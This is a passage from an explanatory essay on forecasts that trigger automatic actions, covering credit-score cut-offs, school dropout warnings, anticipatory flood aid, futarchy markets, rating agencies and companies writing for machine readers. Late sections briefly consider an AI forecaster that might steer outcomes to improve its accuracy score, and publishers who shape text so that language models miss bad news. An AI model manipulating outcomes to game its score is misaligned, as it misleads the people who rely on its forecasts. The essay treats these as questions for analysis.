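| Cut-off | Default rate just below | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 660 | 15.3% | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |

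(These default rates are higher than in the other study partly because they cover three years after the loan, not two.)

Defaults jumped although lenders were no more likely to sell the loans. Bubb and Kaufman attribute the jump to the fixed cost of a check. If a check costs c for each dollar lent and catches a share s of future defaulters, it is worth making only when the chance of default is above c/s. With c at one cent and s at 20%, that means a chance above 5%. Borrowers just above the cut-off score get loans without a check, and 5% of them default. Just below it, the check screens out a fifth of future defaulters, so only about 4% of those who get loans default.

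This model explains the defaults better than it explains the number of loans. In the model, the check turns away a share c of applicants at the cut-off, here 1%. Among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Bubb and Kaufman counted 1,530 with a score of 619 and 3,238 with a score of 620. To produce that gap, a check would have to cost about half the loan. Many applicants below 620 must have dropped out for another reason, perhaps because lenders refused them without checking.

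The two sides also disagree about the effect of anti-predatory lending laws in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues found that the jumps at 620 shrank while the laws were in force, and argued that the laws had made loans harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws restricted risky lending directly and had no effect on the share of loans sold. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), a later study that included loans banks had kept, again found that securitisation affected the screening of subprime borrowers with little documentation.

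Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on the cut-off's origin, because the letters and the software support it. Securitisation may still have made lenders careless in other ways. On either account, a one-point difference in score at the cut-off changed how lenders treated applicants.

The extra defaults just above 620 came mainly from a change in who got a loan, because lenders approved more people who were going to default anyway. The interest rate was only 0.063 percentage points higher just above 620, or about $126 a year on a $200,000 loan, so it doesn't follow that the score caused anyone to default.

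The 620 line later became a minimum in Fannie Mae's software. According to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025), Fannie Mae dropped the minimum for loan files created from 16 November 2025, and the software now relies on its own analysis of risk factors. The software still has to turn that analysis into a recommendation, but applicants can no longer tell from one number whether they fall above or below the cutoff, and researchers can no longer compare applicants who score 619 with those who score 620 to study its effect.

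### School warnings that people could ignore

Wisconsin's dropout warnings also had a cut-off, but nothing happened automatically when a pupil crossed it. The system used more than 40 features to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating on time, with a range of about 0.03 either side of the estimate. Pupils were labelled "high risk" if the whole range was below 0.785, "low risk" if it was all above 0.785, and "moderate risk" otherwise. A pupil with a score of 0.75 was therefore high risk, while one with 0.76 was moderate risk.

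School staff had to log in to see the results, and staff in about two-thirds of districts did so regularly. The state recommended, but did not require, that staff look at high-risk pupils first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that schools had no set instructions for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

The warnings identified pupils who needed help. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. To see whether the label itself made a difference, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of each cutoff between risk levels, who were almost identical apart from the label. They estimated that labelling pupils high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95%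 confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that labelling them moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

These results are compatible with either no effect or a large one. A gain of about five points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Randomised trials elsewhere give more reason for doubt. In one trial of 73 schools, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no measurable effect on suspensions or low grades.

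The Wisconsin scores were also too low. Among White pupils with a score of around 0.35, about 80% graduated on time. Most of this error probably came from the model itself. Successful help from schools would also make pupils do better than forecast, but an effect of five points can hardly explain a gap of 45. The gap was smaller for non-White pupils, who had scores of around 0.6 at the same graduation rate, even though districts with more Black and Hispanic pupils used the system more.

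### The outcomes nobody sees

Wisconsin could see whether every pupil graduated, but a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Fybish and Susnjak note that the lender's future data may then include only approved loans.

This makes some mistakes much harder to correct than others. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a forecast chance of default above 20%, and its model is wrong about two groups of 1,000 applicants:

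- It forecasts 10% for people in their first job, when the true figure is 25%. The lender approves them all, 250 default, and the next model corrects the forecast.
- It forecasts 25% for self-employed people, when the true figure is 10%. The lender refuses them all. It loses 900 good customers, and nothing in its records shows that the forecast was wrong.

Other actions leave different gaps:

| Action | What the institution sees | What it doesn't see |
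|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | No repayment record | Whether the applicant would have repaid |
| Charging a higher rate | Repayment at that rate | Repayment at a lower rate |
| Blocking a card payment | Perhaps a complaint from the customer | Whether a payment nobody asks about was fraud |
| Sounding an alarm | The patient's condition after treatment | What would have happened without treatment |
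| Withholding treatment | The patient's condition without it | What treatment would have achieved |

An incomplete record can also distort a model's predictions for people who clear the cutoff. In Bubb and Kaufman's data, borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it. A model trained only on approved loans could rate a score of 620 as riskier than 619, because its data would omit the applicants below 620 whom the extra checks kept out.

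*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses two partial remedies for models that predict whether treatment is pointless. Developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts had influenced, or look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. But doctors are more likely to ignore a poor forecast when they see a reason for hope, so the patients they treat may do better than the others would have done with treatment. These exceptions are still useful, because if a model alone decides and always gives the same score to the same features, researchers cannot use its records to separate the effect of the score from that of the features.

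### AI agents that act on a score

A lender could have an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, review every application that its mortgage software now refers to a person. Unlike a contract clause, the agent can read the applicant's explanation of a missed payment and decide that it outweighs a low score.

An AI agent that decides loan applications could still respond to a score as uniformly as a contractual clause does. Human underwriters differ, so an applicant whom one refuses may succeed with another. If many lenders' agents ran on the same model with similar instructions, they would share its tendencies. They might, for instance, refuse nearly everyone with a score below 600, even though nobody had instructed them to. A lender could look for such a hidden cut-off by giving its agent the same application many times, changing only the score.

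An agent could also act on the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 40 cents is a forecast of about 40%. Suppose a retailer's agent cancels orders from any supplier whose chance of bankruptcy reaches 40% there. A trader who knew this could buy contracts on a supplier's bankruptcy until the price reached 40 cents, which might take very little money in a market with few other traders. The cancelled orders would then make bankruptcy more likely and the trader's contracts more valuable.

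## Relief payments and group decisions triggered by forecasts

Aid usually reaches flood victims after the damage is done, but some humanitarian funds now pay out before a flood or drought, as soon as a forecast crosses an agreed level. Unlike a collateral clause, which takes cash from a company when its prospects worsen, these triggers send cash to the people in danger.

Aid workers call this anticipatory action. It has three parts, all agreed in advance:

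- **Trigger:** which forecast counts, and how bad it has to be.
- **Money:** a fund that has already promised to pay.
- **Action:** who will receive what, and who will deliver it.

Without such an agreement, agencies would have to debate the forecast, raise money and draw up a plan while the river was rising.

### The 2020 floods in Bangladesh

The United Nations approved a plan of this kind for the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh on 26 June 2020, according to the UN's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action Pilot* (2020). The first of its two triggers was a forecast, made ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. A forecast met this condition on 4 July, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million to three agencies. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* describes the release as automatic.

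The second trigger was a five-day forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met this threshold on 11 July. Three days later the World Food Programme (WFP) began sending 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to poor households' mobile phone accounts. Pople, Hill and colleagues report in *The Importance of Being Early?* (2026) that 23,434 households received the money, on average seven days before the flood peaked in their village. After the 2019 flood, cash from the same fund had arrived about 100 days after the peak.

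Only the decision to pay was automatic. WFP had to telephone about 38,000 households to check their details, and it sent the last payments on 30 July, after the flooding had peaked in most villages.

WFP had time to hire only one payment company, bKash, so it excluded households on its lists that had no working bKash account. Pople and colleagues used these households as a comparison group. They surveyed 6,803 households selected for the payment and 2,235 excluded ones by telephone 10 to 12 weeks later, and surveyed a smaller group after five months.

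| Outcome | Excluded households | Households selected for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The largest difference was in hunger, but those figures depend on what people remembered five months later. The households also weren't assigned at random. An account can stop working for trivial reasons, such as a new SIM card, but people who keep theirs working had slightly more schooling and may be better organised in other ways too. Among respondents with no schooling, the effects on food and life satisfaction were similar, but those on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was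 half as large. The evidence that the money helped is therefore fairly good, but it is weaker for a reduction in flood damage.

It is also unclear how much the timing mattered, because nobody compared these payments with equally large ones made just after the flood. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reported a small gain from receiving the cash one day sooner. In the 2026 version, that gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

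### Where to set the trigger

A low trigger pays for floods that never come, and a high one misses floods that do. Suppose a severe flood comes in 20 of every 100 seasons, and the forecasts are well calibrated:

| Highest forecast of the season | Seasons | Severe floods |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 |
| 25% | 20 | 5 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 |

With a trigger at 50%, the fund pays in 20 seasons. Twelve of these payments reach flood victims and eight are false alarms. The fund misses another eight floods. Lowering the trigger to 20% reduces the missed floods to three but raises the false alarms to 23.

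Whether to pay early depends on how much a false alarm wastes. Suppose a dollar is worth $1 if the fund saves it for later relief, $1.50 if it arrives before a flood, and w if it is paid out and no flood follows. Paying early is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above (1 − w)/(1.50 − w). This threshold is 50% if w is $0.50 and about 29% if w is $0.80. Pople and colleagues note that money sent on a false alarm still goes to poor households, most of which spend it on food, so w is well above zero.

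Using two triggers also limits the waste from false alarms. The ten-day forecast is less certain, but the agencies respond to it mostly with telephone calls and preparation. They hand out the cash only after the five-day forecast. In Bangladesh that forecast is very accurate, so a fund there can have few false alarms without missing many floods. A fund that relied on worse forecasts would have to accept more false alarms or miss more floods.

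### Forecasting the river or the damage

The payments can change the damage but not how much water comes down the Jamuna, so they can't make a forecast of the river right or wrong. A trigger based on a forecast of hunger could have left forecasters with no correct forecast to publish, as the rescue clause did in the earlier default example.

Suppose the fund pays if forecasters expect at least 20% of the listed households to go a day without food. If the survey figures are accurate, a forecast of 29% would trigger the payment, and 11% of the households would then go a day without food. A forecast of 11% would not trigger it, and 29% would go a day without food.

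The payments would hardly affect a forecast for the whole region. They reached about 3% of the population, so even an 18-point fall in hunger among recipients would lower the regional figure by only about half a point. But forecasters who use past floods to predict damage village by village need to know which villages received money, just as the developers of a hospital's model need to know which patients doctors treated.

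### Organisations that let a market decide

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to make decisions, an idea now known as futarchy. Traders price the outcome they expect under each option, and the organisation adopts the option with the better price. MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has run such markets since November 2023, mainly for cryptocurrency projects that hold money in a shared treasury and issue a tradable token. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO* reports a total of 96 proposals for 14 organisations. The crypto investment firm Galaxy reports in *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026) that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 organisations.

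A decision on MetaDAO normally goes like this:

1. Someone writes a proposal, which goes live once people have staked enough tokens on it.
2. The code opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market in the project's token. Trades in the pass market stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the fail market stand only if it fails.
3. People trade for three days.
4. The code compares the average prices in the two markets. It limits how fast each average can move, so a spike in the last minutes has little effect.

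A proposal from outside the project's team passes only if the pass price is at least 3% above the fail price. A team proposal passes unless the pass price is more than 3% below the fail price. If the token trades at $1.00 in both markets, a team proposal passes and an outside proposal fails.

Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* explains how the code cancels trades. A trader who deposits $100 receives 100 pass-dollars and 100 fail-dollars. She might spend the pass-dollars on 100 pass-tokens at $1 each. If the proposal passes, she exchanges the pass-tokens for 100 real tokens, and her fail-dollars become worthless. If it fails, the pass-tokens become worthless, and she exchanges her fail-dollars for the $100 she deposited.

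Projects have used these markets to make large decisions. In September 2026, the project Sanctum used one to approve destroying 259 million of its tokens, about a quarter of the supply. In June, a proposal to close a project and pay its treasury out to token holders passed in another market. But the system isn't fully automatic, because MetaDAO's team can overrule a market in extreme cases.

### A trader who gains by lying

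The two prices are forecasts of the token's value with and without the proposal. Only one can be checked, and traders can influence which one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this can reward a false forecast.

A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever has the higher chance of making a profit according to a prediction market. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company uses a quadratic score to pay each trader for improving on the previous forecast. If a trader changes a forecast from p to her true belief q, she expects to earn 2(q − p)² points, provided the company chooses that option.

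If she reports honestly, solar falls to 1/3 and the company chooses wind. She hasn't changed the wind forecast, so she earns nothing. But if she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar. She then expects to earn 2 × (1/3)², or 2/9 of a point, for her correct forecast about solar. Nobody will find out that she lied about wind, and the company has picked what she considers the worse investment.

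Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the forecaster is honest, her solar forecast has only a 10% chance of being scored, but that score is ten times as large, so she still expects 2/9 of a point from it. If she lies about wind, she expects to lose 2 × (2/5)², or 0.32 points, on that forecast.

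| Trader's forecast for wind | Company always takes the better-looking option | Company takes it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 (honest) | 0 | +0.22 |
| 0 (false) | +0.22 | −0.10 |

They also prove that no scoring system can give every trader in a market a reason to be honest unless each option has some chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an option that the company will never choose, they expect the same payment for any given forecast, so the same forecast is best for both. That forecast can't match both traders' beliefs, so at least one of them has no reason to be honest.

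The result applies to a trader who cares only about the payment for her current forecast. A trader who can trade several times may still gain by misleading others first and correcting them later.

### What randomising would cost

In the example, honest forecasts give wind a 40% chance of profit and solar 33%. Choosing solar 10% of the time lowers the average chance of profit to 39.3%. The company could reduce that loss by choosing solar only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply the solar score by 100. A trader who expects to earn 2/9 of a point would then win or lose about 67 points whenever the company chose solar. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision maker also risks large losses.

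Some methods avoid randomising but have other drawbacks. Chen and colleagues show that a company can ask a single expert to recommend an option instead of forecasting every outcome. An expert who receives 1% of the profits, for example, has good reason to recommend the more profitable option. The company then gets one person's advice instead of the combined knowledge of a market. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a system in which people report at the same time without seeing each other's forecasts, whereas everyone on MetaDAO can see the prices. In that system, people's uncertainty about the decision can make randomising unnecessary.

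MetaDAO always follows the prices, and its traders can face a similar temptation even though they trade tokens instead of receiving scores. Suppose a trader thinks the pass price of $1.30 is correct but the fail price of $1.00 should be $1.20. If she buys in the fail market, she profits only if the proposal fails. She can therefore sell pass-tokens cheaply to push the pass price down until the proposal fails, and the code will cancel those sales. But if other traders buy the cheap pass-tokens and the proposal passes, her sales at the low price will stand.

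The pass price can also mislead when nobody is manipulating it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of a $600,000 marketing campaign with a 20% chance of including a valuable partnership. The campaign would be worth $1.2 million with the partnership and $100,000 without it, so on average the project would lose $280,000. But if traders expect the proposal to pass mainly when the partnership is confirmed, they will pay a high price for pass-tokens, because they get their money back if the proposal fails. The high price can then help the proposal pass before anyone knows whether the campaign includes the partnership. According to the post, the effect partly limits itself, since traders will pay less once they realise that bad versions can pass too.

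The post suggests randomising to fix this. In most cases, chosen at random, the organisation would follow the prices but cancel all the trades. In the rest, the trades would stand and the organisation would decide at random whether to pass the proposal.

Randomising some decisions is unsafe when anyone can write a proposal, unless someone first removes the proposals that must never pass. In a case reported in August 2026, someone submitted a proposal on MetaDAO that would have drained about $1.5 million from the treasury of a project called Umbra, and the market rejected it. If 10% of decisions had depended on a coin toss, the attacker would have had a 5% chance of success, worth $75,000 on average. Staking tokens on a proposal carries no penalty, so the attacker could have tried repeatedly.

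An attacker can also try to get a proposal passed by buying tokens to raise the pass price. In another of the post's examples, a proposer asks for $1 million for useless work. Traders think the token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed, but the proposal needs a pass price of $1.02. The proposer can hold the price there by overpaying four cents for every token that others sell, which is profitable unless they sell more than 25 million. If the proposal fails, the code cancels the purchases and the attempt costs almost nothing. Another forum member replies that he doubts this would work in practice, because he would expect more demands to follow such a payment and would therefore value the token 5% to 10% lower, rather than 1% or 2%. The failed attack on Umbra fits his view, although Solana Compass cites a report that the margin of safety was not enormous.

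Accurate prices don't protect an organisation from threats either. A firm that supports trading in a token could threaten to leave unless it gets an overpriced contract. Because the threat is real, the fail price would drop and the code would approve the contract. The post concludes that people have to screen proposals before trading starts, and warns that those people could block their opponents' proposals and let their own through.

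## How publishers adapt once they know a machine is reading

Before they trade, traders on MetaDAO can read the code that will act on their prices. Rating agencies can likewise find out how a rating will affect a client's loan contracts. Herpfer and Maturana tested whether agencies are slower to downgrade a client when the pricing grid in its loan makes a downgrade expensive. The test used loans whose interest depends only on ratings.

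### Fewer downgrades where they cost the client more

The data cover 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.57% chance of a downgrade. For each loan and quarter, Herpfer and Maturana calculated how much the interest rate would rise if the rating fell by one notch. The average increase was 0.14 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

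When this cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower, a fall of 26%. Over a full year, that would reduce the chance from about 10% to 7.4%. Among companies that agencies downgraded, the same increase in cost was associated with a delay of about 155 days.

The 26% figure comes from comparing each company with itself, over time and across its loans, after allowing for its finances and current rating. But a company that expects to do well might agree to a steeper grid, so Herpfer and Maturana also compared each loan only with itself. They could do this because the steps in a grid are uneven and the contract fixes them at the start. Under Disney's grid, for example, a one-notch downgrade from A- cost 0.035 percentage points, but one from BBB+ cost nothing. If agencies consider this cost, they should be more reluctant to downgrade Disney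 from A- than from BBB+, after allowing for how often they downgrade companies at each rating.

Within loans the effect was larger, at 1.43 points a quarter, but less certain (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 2.7). The cost changes within a loan only when the rating does, so this comparison depends on companies that an agency has already upgraded or downgraded. Agencies avoiding two downgrades in a row could produce the same result, but it held when Herpfer and Maturana left out loans with a downgrade in the previous four years.

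### Other possible reasons

A steep grid also gives a company a reason to hide bad news from the agency. Oil, gas and mining companies could not hide the collapse in commodity prices that began in mid-2014, in which a broad index lost half its value. Even among these companies, Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies mostly downgraded the ones that a downgrade would cost little. This test depends on only 16 downgrades, though.

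Herpfer and Maturana checked whether steep grids are simply more common among safer companies by looking at loans whose interest depends on accounting ratios, so that a downgrade doesn't raise the rate. Among these loans, steeper steps went with about 0.8 points more downgrades a quarter. A result of zero would have been easier to interpret, but this one gives no sign that safer companies tend to have steeper grids.

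The effect also depended on which agency's rating set the interest rate. For S&P, it was 1.2 points stronger when S&P's own rating did. The estimate for Moody's was similar but only weakly significant. Herpfer and Maturana assumed that the better of two ratings always sets the rate, but Wiemann's sample of contracts suggests that the lower one does so almost as often. Their test therefore probably misclassifies some companies with two ratings.

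The extra loan costs are too small for an agency to have held back out of an honest concern that the downgrade itself would push the company towards default. On the median loan of $550 million, one standard deviation of extra cost is about $660,000 a year, and the median borrower had assets of $8.8 billion. The effect was also not significantly stronger at BBB-, where a downgrade does the most harm.

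The effect was much stronger for clients already rated junk, at about three points a quarter. In 2020 these clients brought in 36% of Moody's revenue from rating companies' debt but accounted for only 19% of the ratings. The most likely explanation is therefore that agencies try to please clients who pay them.

Legal penalties made no visible difference. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle US government claims over its ratings of mortgage securities. The estimated effect on company loans then grew from 0.5 to 1.1 points, but the change was not statistically significant. The data end in December 2016, before Moody's settled for $864 million. They cover only seven quarters after the S&P settlement, so the test could have missed a weakening of the effect by as much as two-thirds.

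Lenders seem to have noticed that agencies delay downgrades that would raise a borrower's interest rate. A grid one standard deviation steeper came with a starting rate about 0.04 percentage points higher, even though lenders should accept a lower starting rate when a steeper grid promises them more compensation if the borrower gets into trouble. Herpfer and Maturana's explanation is that lenders expect this compensation to come late.

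### What Moody's promised

These findings are hard to reconcile with Moody's July 2002 promise not to hold back a downgrade because of a trigger. But in a guide from May 2002, which Herpfer and Maturana quote in an appendix, Moody's acknowledged that "its ratings can potentially become self-fulfilling forecasts" and concluded that it had to take particular care to avoid mistaken downgrades.

The two policies are hard to combine. Analysts who take extra care over harmful downgrades will want more evidence before making one, so on average they will downgrade later, even if none of them intends to spare a client.

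The evidence against Moody's in particular is also limited. Only about 5% of the observations come from companies that Moody's alone rated, and the 1.4-point effect for them just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

Before rating a company, Moody's adjusts its reported debt for obligations that the balance sheet leaves out, then adjusts the result for "soft" factors that require judgment. Either adjustment could make the rating more lenient, and Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, found that both were more favourable to companies with rating-based loans, including when those companies suffered an economic shock.

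The favourable treatment was weaker near the investment-grade line and when Fitch also rated the company. Kraft argues that this is because a lenient rating is riskier for an agency's reputation in those cases. Herpfer and Maturana found no weakening at BBB-, but their estimate was imprecise. Companies choose their loans, which could bias Kraft's results more than Herpfer and Maturana's, because Kraft compares companies that have rating-based loans with companies that don't.

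Borrowers adapt too. The American Accounting Association's *Role of credit agencies in determining firms' interest costs on bank loans* (2018) describes Xia Zhang's study of 581 companies from 1994 to 2011. Those with rating-based loans were more likely to improve their ratings by managing their reported cash flow, for example by collecting bills early and paying suppliers late.

These tricks had less effect on the rating when a better rating would have saved the company a lot of interest. Zhang takes this as a sign that agencies look harder at the accounts when more money is at stake, which would count against the idea that agencies are most lenient in those cases. But the effect could also be smaller because agencies were already reluctant to downgrade these clients, so improving the accounts made less difference to the rating.

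### Words that a program counts as negative

Companies also know that programs read their annual reports. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, used download records from the SEC's public database to estimate how many machine readers each company had. They attributed a download to a machine if it came from an internet address that was fetching filings in large batches.

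Companies whose reports were downloaded more often by machines wrote reports that were easier for software to process, with tables and numbers that a program could extract. Downloads by other readers made no difference to how easily software could process the reports. The first profitable trade after a report also came 13 to 22 seconds sooner for each one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads.

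Cao and colleagues studied companies' choice of words by using a change in how programs score text. Many programs had relied on a general-purpose dictionary from Harvard, although nearly three-quarters of the words it lists as negative, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial texts, which soon became the standard. If companies write for programs, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not those on the Harvard list.

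After 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a fall of about 0.1 percentage points, or 5% of the average, in the share of a report's words that were on the new list. In a 50,000-word report with about 1,000 such words, that would be 50 fewer. Use of the Harvard list's negative words did not fall, and by one estimate it rose slightly, perhaps because companies replaced words on the new list with synonyms on the Harvard list.

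Until 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed similar trends. The 2011 cutoff is slightly imprecise because Loughran and McDonald posted their paper online in 2009, though few researchers cited it before 2011. Cao and colleagues also found that companies with many machine readers became more likely to avoid words on the new dictionary's other lists, such as those that suggest lawsuits or uncertainty.

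The change was larger among companies that were about to raise money and smaller among those at greater risk of lawsuits. Companies therefore seem to weigh the gain from a better score against the danger of misleading investors.

A company can see from a word list exactly which words to avoid, but a language model has no such list. Even so, after Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the negative sentiment that BERT detected in reports fell more for companies whose shareholders used AI. A company can learn how a model reacts by comparing its scores for several drafts, and Cao and colleagues cite press accounts of companies that test drafts on such software.

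Executives have also adapted their speech. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that programs might pick up. Managers of companies with more machine readers sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors.

### Writing for language models, or saying less

Investors now give whole filings to general-purpose language models, and companies can buy advice on how to prepare for this, such as DFIN's *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down bad news, but it doesn't name any of them.

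A classroom exercise shows how publishers could influence a machine reader. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try to get a more favourable response from a model by rearranging the sections and paragraphs of an annual report, without rewriting them. Some models give less weight to the middle of a long document, so that is a good place to put bad news. Other students then try to undo the bias.

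Companies also use language models to write. *More Than Human*, a study of calls with investors from 2015 to 2024, found that text written with AI was more positive than other text. But managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used AI less, so the positive tone alone is poor evidence of manipulation.

A company can also respond by publishing fewer forecasts. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* offers a model in which human readers sometimes overlook a company's forecast. AI never overlooks one, but when the company has published nothing, it may invent one. This makes silence more attractive for two reasons:

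- A company that stays silent may benefit if the AI attributes a good forecast to it.
- A company that does publish gains less, because investors allow for the chance that the AI made the forecast up.

Invented forecasts were a real problem at the time. When researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 about companies' forecasts 10,000 times, it often reported a forecast where there was none or missed one that existed.

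They then compared companies before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Companies followed by analysts with technical training issued forecasts less often after the launch, a drop relative to other companies equal to 19.8% of the average rate. The two groups had behaved alike before the launch and diverged one quarter after it.

This evidence is weaker than that of the word-list study because the researchers could not observe which analysts used AI. A survey they cite found that 46% of workers with science and technology degrees used generative AI at work, against 40% of those with business or economics degrees. A difference of six percentage points seems too small to cause such a large drop. Companies with technically trained analysts may also have faced more uncertainty about how AI would affect their own business, which would be a good reason to forecast less. If newer models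 invent fewer forecasts than ChatGPT 3.5 did, the benefit of staying silent will shrink.

### The ability to anticipate and the motive to use it

Rating agencies and companies can evidently anticipate how a contract or program will respond, and they change what they publish accordingly to get money from clients and investors. A forecaster scored only for accuracy, as an AI model might be, doesn't have that motive. It would gain from triggering a response only if the response made the outcome easier to predict, as in the earlier example where the forecast that ruined the company scored better. None of these studies tests whether a forecaster would trigger a response for that reason.

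Such a forecaster would also need to know more than the agencies did. An agency that wants to spare a client extra interest only has to read the pricing grid. To improve its accuracy score in the same way, it would need to know how much the extra interest changes the client's chance of default, which no contract states.

In rating-based loans, a rating agency's interest in accuracy can conflict with its interest in fees. An agency that cared only about accuracy would downgrade a company as soon as its finances deteriorated. Herpfer and Maturana found some evidence that the conflict makes ratings less accurate. Among companies with the same rating, those facing a costlier downgrade were slightly closer to default by a standard measure, although only one of two estimates was statistically significant.

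Scoring an agency's forecasts for accuracy would do little to stop it from understating risk. Suppose a company's chance of default within a year doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the agency leaves its forecast at 0.2%. Its expected squared error is only 0.1% higher than if it had raised the forecast to 0.4%, so even a small fee could outweigh the penalty.

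## Why fast and predictable responses make a forecaster's influence learnable

A contract states when a clause takes effect, but not how much the clause raises the chance of default. A forecaster would have to learn that from what happens after its own forecasts. How hard this is depends on the size of the effect, how reliably the consumer responds, how soon the outcome arrives and how many similar cases there are.

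### How many cases it takes

Take the collateral clause from the earlier example, which raises a company's chance of default from 10% to 30%. Suppose an agency picks half of a group of similar companies at random and publishes forecasts above the 20% trigger for them. It publishes forecasts below the trigger for the rest, then compares the two default rates, p₁ and p₂. The number of companies it needs in each half is roughly

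n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.84 reflects two common standards. The agency has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect if the clause has none, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as supposed. For 10% and 30%, n is 59.

If the consumer reacts only one time in ten, the average default rate above the trigger is 12%, and the agency needs about 3,830 companies in each half. The table gives other cases.

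| Response to crossing the trigger | Default rate below and above | Companies needed in each half |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% and 30% | 59 |
| Nine times in ten | 10% and 28% | 71 |
| Half the time | 10% and 20% | 196 |
| One time in ten | 10% and 12% | 3,830 |
| Always, but with a tiny effect | 10% and 10.1% | 1.4 million |
| Always, among very safe companies | 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,820 |

The last two rows show that an automatic response isn't always learnable. A pricing grid can work perfectly and still have an effect too small to detect. In Moody's data, only 0.1% of investment-grade borrowers defaulted within a year. The 771 companies in Moody's survey of rating triggers would take about 20 years to supply the cases in the last row, even if Moody's gave half of them false ratings.

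An agency can learn faster by watching measures other than defaults, such as a company's remaining cash. It can also learn faster from an unreliable consumer if it sees who reacted. If a random tenth of consumers react, the agency can compare the companies they reacted to with the rest, and about 430 companies above the trigger are enough. But people who choose when to react rarely choose at random. A lender may call for collateral only from companies it already distrusts, which would have defaulted more often anyway.

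Some publishers have far more chances than others to learn how their forecasts influence outcomes. A large lender may score thousands of applicants in a month, while AIG's three-notch downgrade happened once.

### What delay adds

The longer a forecaster waits for the outcome, the more other causes affect it. In the study of RavenPack's news scores, a correct relevance score moved the share price by an extra 0.45 basis points within five seconds. Suppose a share normally moves by 1% a day and is evenly volatile throughout the day. It then normally moves by about 1.5 basis points in five seconds, and comparing two groups of about 165 articles each would detect the effect. Over a full trading day, the normal movement is 100 basis points, and detecting the same effect would take about 770,000 articles in each group.

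Prices move more than usual just after news, so a real test needs more than 165 articles. Measuring the effect over a day would still take far more articles than measuring it over five seconds, and this calculation assumes that the effect lasts all day, though most such effects don't.

Random groups at least protect an agency from being misled by a recession, because it hits both halves. An agency that replaces its whole model has no second half to compare with. If a recession raises defaults from 10% to 14% in the year after the change, the agency could mistake those four points, twice the effect of a clause that works one time in ten, for the effect of its new forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes from outside ones, such as an ageing population in a hospital's data, and note that a model's effects may appear only after it has been in use for some time. By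 then, more outside changes have accumulated.

### When the same facts always give the same forecast

Agencies don't publish false forecasts at random. Most forecasting models are deterministic, meaning they give the same forecast whenever the facts are the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that past records, however many there are, generally can't reveal the effect of such a model's forecasts.

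Suppose a lender's model uses a single measure of debt, x, and always forecasts a default rate of 0.5x. The true default rate is 0.3x plus 0.2 times the forecast, which comes to 0.4x. The lender's records would look exactly the same in two other worlds:

- Forecasts have no effect, and debt alone produces a default rate of 0.4x.
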